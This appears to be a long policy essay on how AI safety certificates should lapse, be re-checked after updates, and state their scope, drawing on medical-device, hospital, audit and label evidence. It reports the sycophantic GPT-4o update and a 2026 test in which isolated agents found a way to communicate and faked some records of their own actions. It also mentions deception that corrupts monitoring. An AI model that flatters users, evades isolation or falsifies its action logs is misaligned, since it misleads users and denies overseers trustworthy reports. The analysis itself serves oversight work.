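Suppose the software firm updates the assistant every month and each update has a 5% chance of adding a serious fault. The chance of a year with no new serious faults is 0.95^12, or about 54%.

| Chance that an update adds a serious fault | No fault after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 97% | 94% | 89% |
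| 5% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 10% | 73% | 53% | 28% |

The 5% is invented, and the calculation assumes that updates are independent and that faults stay until somebody finds them. On the same assumptions, a perfect retest once a year would leave hospitals using a faulty version for an average of 3.3 months a year. Quarterly retests, which AIUC-1 requires, would cut this to about five weeks. Testing each update before release would work better than either retest schedule. Even a test that caught only 80% of the faults would cut the chance of a fault per update from 5% to 1%, and raise the chance of a clean year to 89%.

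### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Testing before release works only if the tests cover the right behaviour and the company acts on what its testers notice. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says ChatGPT had 500 million users a week. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

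OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this passed review. The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful when tested alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

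Before the launch, the new version of the model generally did well in automated tests of its behaviour, and real users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results and decided to launch. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

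The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it measured whether people approved of the answers, and the training had just taught the model to win approval. A model that had learnt to flatter would probably do well too, so the good result was little evidence against the testers' worry.

OpenAI finished the release on 25 April, watched how people used it over the weekend, and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who was concerned that OpenAI had released a model whose goals "so clearly" differed from the ones the company wanted.

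This is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders can't check how the internal discussion went, but much of it reflects badly on the company, which called the launch "the wrong call". A tester's misgiving could prompt one more test rather than always stop a release, since testers presumably have misgivings about good updates too. Scoring a few hundred conversations for flattery would have taken far less effort than withdrawing a model from all of ChatGPT.

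Withdrawal took only days because anyone who used the product could see the fault. If the update had instead made the model omit follow-up appointments from one letter in 500, people watching it for a weekend would probably have noticed nothing.

OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update properly, because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that its release notes had lacked detail. Anyone who relies on a certificate, such as a hospital, can't retest after a change they never hear about. The company promised to explain the known limitations of even small updates, to add a trial phase for volunteers, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good.

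### Recalls of AI medical devices

There are better statistics on medical devices, because American regulators publish recall records. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA to those records. Sixty of the devices had been recalled, 182 times in total. Most of the recalls were for errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 43% came within a year of clearance.

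That percentage can mislead because it counts recalls instead of devices, and a few devices had many recalls. Many of the devices were also too new to have had a late recall. The researchers' estimates of how long devices go without a recall avoid both problems. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall within a year, another 3.1% in the following two years and 1.7% in the two years after that. The yearly rate roughly halves after the first year and then falls again. Most AI devices never had a recall, but the risk is highest just after clearance, when buyers have the most reason to feel reassured by it.

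Early recalls may have little to do with updates. Nearly all these devices reached the market by the FDA's quicker route, which does not require makers to test them on patients first, so many of the faults were probably there from the start. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. The link is less certain in a later study. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 of 903 devices were recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. Devices with no information about clinical studies had a 39% higher rate of recall than those with published studies, but the data were also consistent with anything from a 16% lower rate to one three and a half times as high. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not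 confirm the numbers in the first study.

### Approving changes in advance

Requiring a new application for every change to a medical device would discourage makers from fixing faults. The FDA addresses this problem with the predetermined change control plan. Under the agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it agrees, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still require a new application.

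If the discharge-letter assistant were a medical device, its plan might let the firm retrain it every quarter on recent letters, provided two pharmacists then checked 2,000 new drafts and found no more than four with a wrong drug or dose. The plan would not cover moving the assistant to children's wards. Such a plan is more demanding than a one-off approval because the firm has to set the test and the passing mark before it knows how the update will perform.

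The maker still runs the tests and judges the results, and a plan can include only tests that somebody thought of beforehand. GPT-4o would have passed a plan that consisted of OpenAI's launch tests. Such a plan therefore suits changes whose risks people understand, such as retraining on newer data of the same sort, much better than a switch to a different language model.

### Six ways to reopen a review

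| Device | What sets it off | Who acts | What it costs | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry date | The calendar | The holder applies and the issuer retests | A full test each time | The system changes long before the date |
| Change trigger | An update, a new tool or a new use | The developer reports it and the issuer decides what to retest | A test for each important change | The developer calls the change minor |
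| Incident trigger | Harm or a near miss | The deployer reports it; the developer or regulator investigates | Little until something happens | Nobody connects the harm with the system |
| Continuous monitoring | A measurement outside its normal range | Staff of the developer or deployer | Software, and people to read the alerts | It misses what it does not measure, or staff ignore it |
| Random back-check | A lottery | A second, independent examiner | Repeating a small share of the tests | Checks are too rare, or firms hear of them beforehand |
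| Revocation | Evidence that the pass no longer holds | The issuer or a regulator | Lost sales and interrupted service | Buyers never find out |

Expiry dates are the simplest of these because nobody has to notice anything. They also put the burden on the holder, who loses the certificate by doing nothing. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. One of them, Tinglong Dai, said in a news release quoted by Optometry Times (2025) that regulators should either require proper human studies first or "give approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work". But an expiry date is a crude guess about how fast a product changes, and a yearly date is too infrequent for software that is updated monthly.

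Change triggers follow the product itself, as the EU's and Connecticut's rules on reassessment do. The difficulty is deciding which changes matter. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a fixed set of old cases and on some fresh ones, and offers a simple measure of drift between two versions:

D = the probability that g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)

Here x is a request, and g is the type of outcome that a version chooses, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. Suppose the firm runs 1,000 old cases through two versions of its assistant, and the type of outcome differs in 30. D is then 3%, and a pharmacist can examine those 30 cases in two and a half hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000. The differences may be improvements. D also does not detect changes within an answer, so if a letter now has the wrong dose, the type of outcome is still the same. The firm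 needs to check correctness separately.

A series of small updates can add up to a large change even if each one falls below the threshold for reopening the review. If each of 12 monthly updates alters the outcome for a random 1% of requests, about 11% of requests will have had their outcome altered since certification by the end of the year. Comparing each new version with the certified one, as well as with last month's, would reveal the total change.

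Incident triggers require few resources, and the recall data suggest that incident reports can warn of problems. Ren and colleagues found that devices flagged by one tool for collecting problem reports were recalled at about four times the rate of unflagged devices, though the true figure could be anywhere from almost no difference to 13 times. A reopened case may still take years to resolve. When Lee and colleagues finished their study, 59% of the recalls were unresolved, and 20 had been open for more than three years.

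Monitoring can find faults before anyone reports harm, but it produces false alarms. If a hospital tracks 20 measurements a day and each has a 1% chance of straying outside its range by chance, staff will get about 73 false alarms a year. If only one real fault occurs in that time, staff could reasonably expect almost every alarm to be false, and would probably give the real one no more attention than the rest. Widening the ranges reduces false alarms but delays the real one. Automatic graders can drift too. *Lost in Refusal* advises running harmless questions through the same grader after fine-tuning, since a change in the style of the answers can alter the grader's results even when safety has not changed.

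Revocation is the only one of the six that takes a certificate away from a holder who wants to keep it, and a certifier paid by that holder may hesitate to do so. News of the revocation also has to reach people who saw the certificate months ago. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes machine-readable certificates with an expiry date and a current status. An issuer could suspend one after a serious incident, a change in the model's behaviour or a new regulation, and a hospital's software could check the status before running the assistant. This is one engineer's design, and nobody has tried it at scale. It would solve the problem of out-of-date certificates, but somebody would still have to decide when to revoke one.

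### Surprise inspections in American hospitals

Hospital accreditation combines several of these devices. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits American hospitals, inspects each one without warning every 18 to 36 months. Miller's *Under Scrutiny* describes a study led by Michael Barnett that covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. It compared patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, who entered hospital during an inspection week with those who entered in the three weeks before or after.

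Among patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions, with an uncertainty range of 0.01 to 0.22 points. In major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was 0.38 points. Hospitals do not choose the inspection week, so sicker patients are unlikely to have avoided it. The researchers also assigned the hospitals random inspection dates 1,000 times, and the real difference was larger than 99.5% of the simulated ones.

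The benefit disappeared soon after the inspectors left. It also did not come from the things they look at most closely, since infection rates, for example, did not change. The researchers suspect that doctors and nurses paid more attention while being watched, but they could not show it.

The same accredited hospitals did slightly better when they were being observed than when they were not. This suggests that the direct effect of a visit is short, and at the Joint Commission's pace it covers only one week in 80 to 150. The study had no unaccredited hospitals for comparison, so it does not show that accreditation makes staff careless in the other weeks.

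Accreditation might also have lasting effects, which this study could not detect. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review of the research, found 15 studies with positive effects on patients' outcomes, five with no effect, and none with an overall harmful effect. Some of these studies compared hospitals that complied well with hospitals that complied badly, and a well-run hospital is likely to comply well and have good outcomes even if accreditation has no effect. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, which followed hospitals over time, found no significant improvement in effectiveness, efficiency or safety. Hospital deaths rose after accreditation, and the researchers could not explain why. Periodic review seems to help in some systems and not in others, so regulators who copy it for AI should measure whether it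 works.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Review also depends on whether reviewers report what they find. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to get a yearly audit from private firms, which the plants chose and paid. Auditors needed qualifications, could serve a plant for at most three years in a row and risked losing their licence for false reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of audits still wrongly reported a reading as within the legal limit. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

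The researchers and the state's regulator tried a different arrangement at about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lottery.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Independent engineers went back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more.

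Auditors at these plants were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the change came from their incentives rather than from better auditors joining the scheme. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if an honest report reached the regulator.

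This study is probably the best evidence on how to organise audits, because it measures how a randomised change in the rules affected the harm they are meant to prevent. It can't show which part of the change was responsible. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others: an auditor could take a higher fee and still cheat if nobody checked, and checks would achieve less if plants could keep hiring auditors known to be lenient. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator began requiring random assignment of auditors in 2015.

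Back-checks can be rare and still be effective. If an auditor takes ten readings and engineers have a 20% chance of repeating each one, there is an 89% chance that they will repeat at least one. Rare checks therefore work where auditors have many clients. With only two readings, the chance falls to 36%. A firm that audits one or two frontier developers would be in roughly that position, so regulators would need to check a much larger share of its work.

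The engineers in Gujarat typically returned ten days after the audit, so their visits tested the auditor's honesty but gave little evidence of whether the plant stayed clean. AI examiners could check both by rerunning a sample of the original letters, first on the certified version to check the tester and then on the version now in use to check for drift. Repeating a test is cheaper for software than for a chimney, as long as the developer has kept the old version. The results may be less conclusive, though, because experts may disagree about whether a model's answer is dangerous, whereas laboratories usually agree about a water sample.

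### Findings that lapse by themselves

Most of these mechanisms leave a pass in force until somebody acts. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that a finding about frontier AI should instead lose its full status automatically when a condition it depends on stops holding, until an auditor has looked again. Each finding would list those conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model, and state what counts as a material change.

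How often something is reviewed would depend on how quickly it changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year. Each training run, release or incident would prompt its own review. Automated monitoring would track whatever can change from day to day, such as settings and the model's behaviour.

For the discharge-letter assistant, the finding would lapse the day the firm moved to a newer language model, and the hospital would not have to prove that the new version was worse. After the Lion Air crash, officials waited for data showing that the 737 MAX was unsafe. Under a rule like this, they would have asked sooner whether pilots responded as the certificate assumed, if someone had written that assumption down as a condition.

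That proviso is the main weakness, because automatic lapse protects only against changes that the conditions mention and somebody measures. A model version is easy to track, but a change in how people use the product is harder to detect. The shift towards using ChatGPT for personal advice, for example, might not have breached any condition. Developers would also press for vague conditions, because precise ones are breached more often. Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody has yet agreed how large a change should require a new review.

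Lapses could also delay repairs. If closing a security hole suspended the certificate, a firm might leave the hole open until the next scheduled audit. The proposal allows for a flag instead of a full downgrade. A short grace period for urgent fixes would also help, though it would give firms a reason to call their updates urgent. Hospitals must also respond when a finding lapses, because if their contracts let them keep using the system as before, the lapse has no effect beyond a changed web page.

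### Whether constant review is worth the trouble

The obvious objection is the expense. Rechecking 2,000 letters at five minutes each takes 167 hours, so doing it every month would occupy more than one full-time pharmacist. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study by Canada's National Research Council for the country's AI safety institute, reports that a reliable estimate for a fine-tuned model requires several rounds of training and testing under different settings, which uses considerable computing power and energy. The expense would burden small firms most, and some would leave the market to larger ones.

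The earlier rule about when to stop checking also applies to updates. The full check takes 167 hours, which costs about £6,700 at £40 an hour. If an update has a 5% chance of adding a fault that would cost the hospital £1 million, and the check catches 80% of such faults, it avoids an expected loss of £40,000 and is worth doing. For a small change of wording with a 0.5% chance of such a fault, the check avoids an expected loss of £4,000, so it is not worth doing for one hospital. Checking 200 letters for £670 would be worthwhile even if it caught only 40% of faults. Across the firm's 40 hospitals, the full check would still avoid an expected loss of £160,000. The cost is therefore a good reason not to make every hospital retest every update, but it does little to justify exempting the developer.

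The second part of the objection, that frequent review becomes a routine, is harder to answer. Gujarat's regulator barely looked at the audits it received because it believed they were inaccurate, yet it kept collecting them for years. A fixed set of test letters also becomes less useful over time, as developers learn what is in it. The study of surprise inspections doesn't show that inspecting hospitals every week would save more lives. Staff may have been more alert because the visits were unusual, and nobody has tested what happens when visits become routine.

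Fresh cases and unpredictable dates should slow this decay. Examiners could also measure it if, once or twice a year, the firm gave them a version of the assistant with a known fault, without telling them which version it is or releasing it to any hospital. If they pass it, they are no longer finding the faults the monthly review is meant to catch, and the hospitals should stop relying on its results until the examiners have worked out why.

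## How to keep the scope of a test attached to its result

A safety certificate may lapse when the firm changes its language model, but that condition protects a hospital only if the hospital knows about it. Badges and procurement forms usually omit such conditions. Certifiers could reword the mark, rate their confidence in the result, restrict advertising or give buyers a list of unfinished checks. Much of the evidence on whether these remedies work comes from food labels, company reports and chatbot warnings.

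### Naming the property and listing the gaps

The easiest remedy is to name the certified property on the badge. "Drug doses tested, version 3.2" is harder to mistake for a general verdict than "Certified safe AI", and the limits stay with the badge when a salesperson copies it to another web page. Some readers will still assume that a firm careful about doses is careful about everything.

The certifier can also list what nobody tested. Brundage and colleagues want every report on a frontier AI audit to name the risks and information the auditor left out and explain why. If the auditor ran out of time before testing children's wards, a hospital buying the system knows it still needs to test the system there, but if the firm refused access, the hospital has reason to be suspicious. Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion from a refusal unless the firm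 could justify it.

No list of gaps can be complete, so it is safer for a certificate to list everything the examiner tested, treat the rest as untested, and give the most important gaps as examples. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AutoGPT, a program that in early 2023 used several copies of a language model to carry out plans with many steps. According to the paper, no internal audit of the model had foreseen this use. A list of exclusions written in 2022 would therefore not have mentioned it, and a reader might have taken the omission as approval.

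Firms have a good reason to resist such lists. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a firm that documents its product's limitations shows regulators, plaintiffs and competitors its weaknesses, while a rival that discloses little avoids this exposure. Certifiers can reduce the disadvantage of disclosing by requiring every firm to fill in the same list, so that buyers can compare one firm's gaps with another's.

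Restricting advertisements is harder for governments than for private certifiers, at least in America. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled against the FDA, which had refused to allow health claims on food without strong scientific support. The court criticised the agency for not considering whether a disclaimer could keep a weaker claim from misleading people. A private certifier can avoid this problem by contract, for instance by letting a firm show the mark only beside the version tested, but someone then has to check that the firm's website complies.

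### What happened when the FDA graded health claims

After the ruling, two FDA researchers, Derby and Levy (2005), tested whether disclaimers did what the court had hoped. In *Effects of Strength of Science Disclaimers*, they showed people labels for ordinary foods, such as eggs with a claim that selenium may reduce the risk of cancer. Some labels described the evidence with phrases such as "promising but not conclusive" or "limited and not conclusive". Others graded it B, C or D. Claims with the strongest evidence had no disclaimer or grade.

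People could tell how strong the evidence was from the grades, but not from the wording. However, they thought the science behind graded claims was more certain than the science behind ungraded ones, which was the opposite of the scheme's purpose. A grade of B may have looked like an endorsement because someone had evidently assessed the claim. People also did not think less of the food's health benefits when the evidence was weaker.

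Other research on these claims is also discouraging. Packaging World's *FTC criticizes health claims* reports a study in which only 22% of consumers could put the three disclaimers in the right order, compared with the about 17% expected from guessing. Berhaupt-Glickstein and Hallman (2017), in *Communicating scientific evidence in qualified health claims*, note that consumers tend to misread such claims as a verdict on the whole product. They also found 36 different formats among 53 claims, which would make any scale hard to learn.

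Hospital buyers have more time than shoppers and can learn a scale they use often. But an AI certifier should print the whole scale on every certificate, including top-grade ones, so that nobody has to guess how an ungraded product compares.

Extra detail can also make a label more persuasive without making it more informative. In one of the MyJob experiments, the label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised trust more than the plain label did, even though its details described the system's merits and gave readers nothing to check.

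### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants already classify their work by how much checking it involves. The audit of a public company's annual accounts gives reasonable assurance, which means the auditor has gathered enough evidence to state an opinion that the accounts are fair. In a limited-assurance review, the auditor does much less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest a serious error. Most large American companies that pay for outside assurance of their environmental and social reports choose the limited kind.

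*Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers notice the difference between limited and reasonable assurance. The participants were 117 MBA students, who stood in for private investors, and 110 experienced auditors. They received a fictional electronics company's report on its water use, with an auditor's statement giving one of the two levels of assurance. The limited version included a warning that a review is "substantially less in scope than an examination".

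Both groups had less confidence in the report when the assurance was limited, so readers can tell the levels apart. But the students trusted the limited version more than the auditors did, while the two groups did not differ significantly over the reasonable version. Inattention cannot explain the gap, because participants had to answer questions about the level of assurance correctly before continuing. The students had read the warning that assurance was limited but still underestimated how much less work that implied. However, the auditors' confidence is only a benchmark, and they may also be wrong about how reliable limited assurance is.

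Better wording can help, as another experiment found: readers could distinguish limited from reasonable assurance only when the report compared the two. Better-informed readers could tell them apart when only the limited-assurance reports included the comparison, as the rules then required, but less-informed readers could do so only when both kinds of report included it. This fits the food-label results, in which the ungraded top level caused much of the confusion.

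People may recognize different levels of assurance without acting differently. In Schneider (2020), *Does level of CPA firm assurance affect investing decisions?*, the level of assurance affected how people assessed risk, but apparently not how much they invested.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an auditor of a frontier developer can have in a conclusion. They give rough estimates of each level's cost, and their views on feasibility date from January 2026.

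| Level | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | What they can miss | Cost and feasibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | One system for a few weeks, mainly by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out, and practices that differ from written policy | $300,000 to $600,000; feasible |
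| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's practices for months, with partial inside access, staff interviews and reruns of some company tests | That their samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | Faults outside the samples, secret training runs and skilled fraud | $1 million or more; expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | All the company's activities for several years, with full access to its models and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or the supply of hardware | Several million dollars a year; not yet feasible, early 2027 at best |
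| AAL-4, very high | The same activities, with tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year; not yet feasible, late 2027 at best |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They link AAL-4 to uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

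The column on trust is the most useful part of the scheme because a buyer can compare it with what they know about the supplier. A hospital that has caught a supplier misdescribing its product should not rely on even a favourable AAL-1 report about that supplier, because the auditor has taken most of the supplier's statements at face value.

The levels also help avoid what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which an audit is right about what it examined but misleading about the company. For example, a developer may run its best-known product carefully while giving one large customer a version with weaker safeguards. An AAL-1 audit of the main product would be accurate but would not reveal the second version, which an AAL-3 audit would include in its scope.

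Readers could easily mistake the levels for grades of safety. At AAL-3, an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor, but a marketing department could still shorten "audited at AAL-3" to "AAL-3 safe". The evidence on limited assurance also suggests that people will trust AAL-1 reports too much, even if they understand that AAL-1 is the lowest level. An auditor at that level might report that a three-week test found no evidence of a dangerous ability, and many readers would conclude that the ability is absent. Several of the people who proposed the levels work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and would benefit from more audits, but they are unusually frank about what each level misses.

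### Warnings that change opinions more than behaviour

A scope statement works partly as a warning, and *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* shows how little a warning may achieve. The experiment, with 2,610 people, tested two warnings about flattery and a notice that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." Legislators have proposed notices like the last one, but it had no detectable effect on any outcome measured.

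The two warnings stayed on screen throughout the conversation. People who saw them rated the chatbot as less objective and less trustworthy, but felt just as understood by it. The warnings also made little difference to the study's two measures of influence, which were how sure people were that they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

The title is slightly stronger than the results support. Before collecting data, the researchers decided that any benefit smaller than 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter. The two warnings and the two measures of influence give four comparisons, and only one ruled out a benefit of 0.15 or more. In the other three, the true benefit could have been as large as 0.17 to 0.20. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

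Warnings about flattery may be especially hard to act on, because people cannot easily look up whether they were right in an argument. A doctor who reads that nobody tested an assistant for missing appointments, by contrast, can compare the letter with the patient's record. Earlier evidence on drugs is mixed. Short explanations of what FDA approval does not cover helped people choose between drugs, but a warning about a lung cancer drug barely changed what doctors planned to do. A certificate therefore probably needs to give readers a task as well as a warning.

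### A badge rewritten

Suppose a local authority uses software to screen applications for housing benefit. The software flags people who are probably not eligible, and a caseworker makes the decision. The supplier's website has a badge that reads "Independently certified fair and accurate AI". Here is the same test result with its scope attached:

| Part | Rewritten certificate |
| --- | --- |
| Mark | "Tested for wrongly flagging eligible people. Version 4.1 only." |
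| Approved use | New applications on English forms, with a caseworker deciding every case |
| Result | The system wrongly flagged 18 of 1,200 eligible people (1.5%) |
| Result by group | Employees and pensioners: 10 of 1,000 (1%). Self-employed people: 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Confidence | 95% confidence that the overall rate is below 2.2%, and below 7.1% for self-employed people |
| Level of assurance | Limited, the lower of two levels. We tested for three weeks and took the supplier's word that customers receive this version |
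| Remaining risk | About 750 wrong flags a year among 50,000 eligible applicants, and possibly 1,100 |
| Not tested | Renewals, forms in other languages, ineligible people whom the system misses, and whether caseworkers correct wrong flags. We could not compare results by race or disability because the supplier had no data |
| Lapses | On 30 September 2027, or earlier if the supplier changes the version or the government changes the benefit rules |
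| Checks the authority still has to do | Run 300 past applications from eligible self-employed people in its own area. Plant wrong flags to see whether caseworkers catch them. Record every flag that a caseworker overturns |
| Who paid | The supplier |

The word "fair" is gone because the examiner had no data on race or disability. The results by group also show something a simple pass would hide, which is that the certificate's overall upper bound of 2.2% holds only where the mix of applicants resembles the one in the test. In an area where half of the eligible applicants are self-employed, the authority should expect to flag 2.5% of eligible people wrongly.

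The list of remaining checks is probably the most valuable addition, because it saves readers from having to work out what the exclusions imply. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) similarly lists concrete recommendations among its requirements for a good assessment, along with evidence that the assessment method works. The authority's purchasing form could then replace "Safety certification? Yes" with "Which checks remain, who will do them, and by what date?" An official could still fill that in carelessly, but an inspector could follow up on the name and date.

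Many people will not read the longer version. Members of the public might see only the mark, while the authority's buyers get the table and its technical staff get the full report. Each shorter version could omit the test's limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a summary of its audit together with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. Certifiers could apply the same rule to badges.

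### Whether certification is a useful signal

Supporters of certification may worry that so many qualifications would remove its main benefit, which is that busy people can use it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of Americans and 55% of AI experts said they had little or no faith that companies would handle AI responsibly. Many buyers will therefore want more than a developer's word. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that developers would volunteer for verification to earn "a trusted signal". The European think tank interface adds that a carmaker can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a small firm building on a large company's AI model usually has to accept that company's terms. Independent validation would give small firms the evidence they can't demand for themselves.

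This is a strong argument for certificates, and it doesn't require them to be vague. A small firm can act on "tested for wrong flags, version 4.1" almost as quickly as on "certified safe". The supplier loses more from the narrower wording, because fewer products sell with it.

Depp argues in *Certified Uncertain* that official checkpoints are dangerous because people treat them as guarantees. A company could advertise its compliance as proof of safety, and jurors might believe the government had vouched for the product. Depp also expects large developers to welcome costly rules that keep out smaller rivals. The main example is a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate, although the test was supposed to isolate them. Investigators later found that in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had faked some records of their own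 actions. An examiner who relies on such records needs to state whether anyone verified them.

The surveys of patients and doctors support Depp's claim that people read too much into official approval, but they do not show that private marks are any safer. People in the CHI interviews treated certification in general as a sign of trustworthiness, and a private examiner certified the maker of the PIP implants. Depp's alternative, an assurance case, is close to the rewritten certificate. It is a written argument, like the Nimrod's safety case, and it has to set out the intended use, the conditions and "where that assurance ends". The main disagreement is over whether the state should be able to block a product that lacks one. Depp also opposes making compliance an automatic defence in court. Connecticut's pilot avoids this by admitting a verification only as evidence, and only for the risks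 it covers.

Depp relies on competition between auditors to keep them honest. Gujarat's experience suggests that when firms choose and pay their own auditors, competition can reward leniency. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes something closer to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat. A federal body would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, using money from an industry fee. The fee would be optional, so the developers with the most to hide could stay out.

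The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) supports outside assessment, with conditions. According to CDT (2025), the assurance an assessment gives depends partly on its independence, and therefore on whether the company controls which systems the assessor examines, which questions they ask and what they publish. Independence is separate from specificity, so a fully independent review can still be too general to support a decision, and engineers can find their company's own narrow test very useful. The rewritten certificate is specific, but it would need another row to show who chose the 1,200 applications.

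CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. In the benefits example, the most serious danger may be that caseworkers accept wrong flags without checking them, and the examiner did not test for that. The certificate discloses this gap, but a better test would have included the caseworkers.

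CDT's example is New York City's law on hiring tools, which it considers too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Clearer labels would not have fixed that, because even a perfect scope statement would tell applicants what an audit had left out, such as age and disability, without requiring anyone to test for them.
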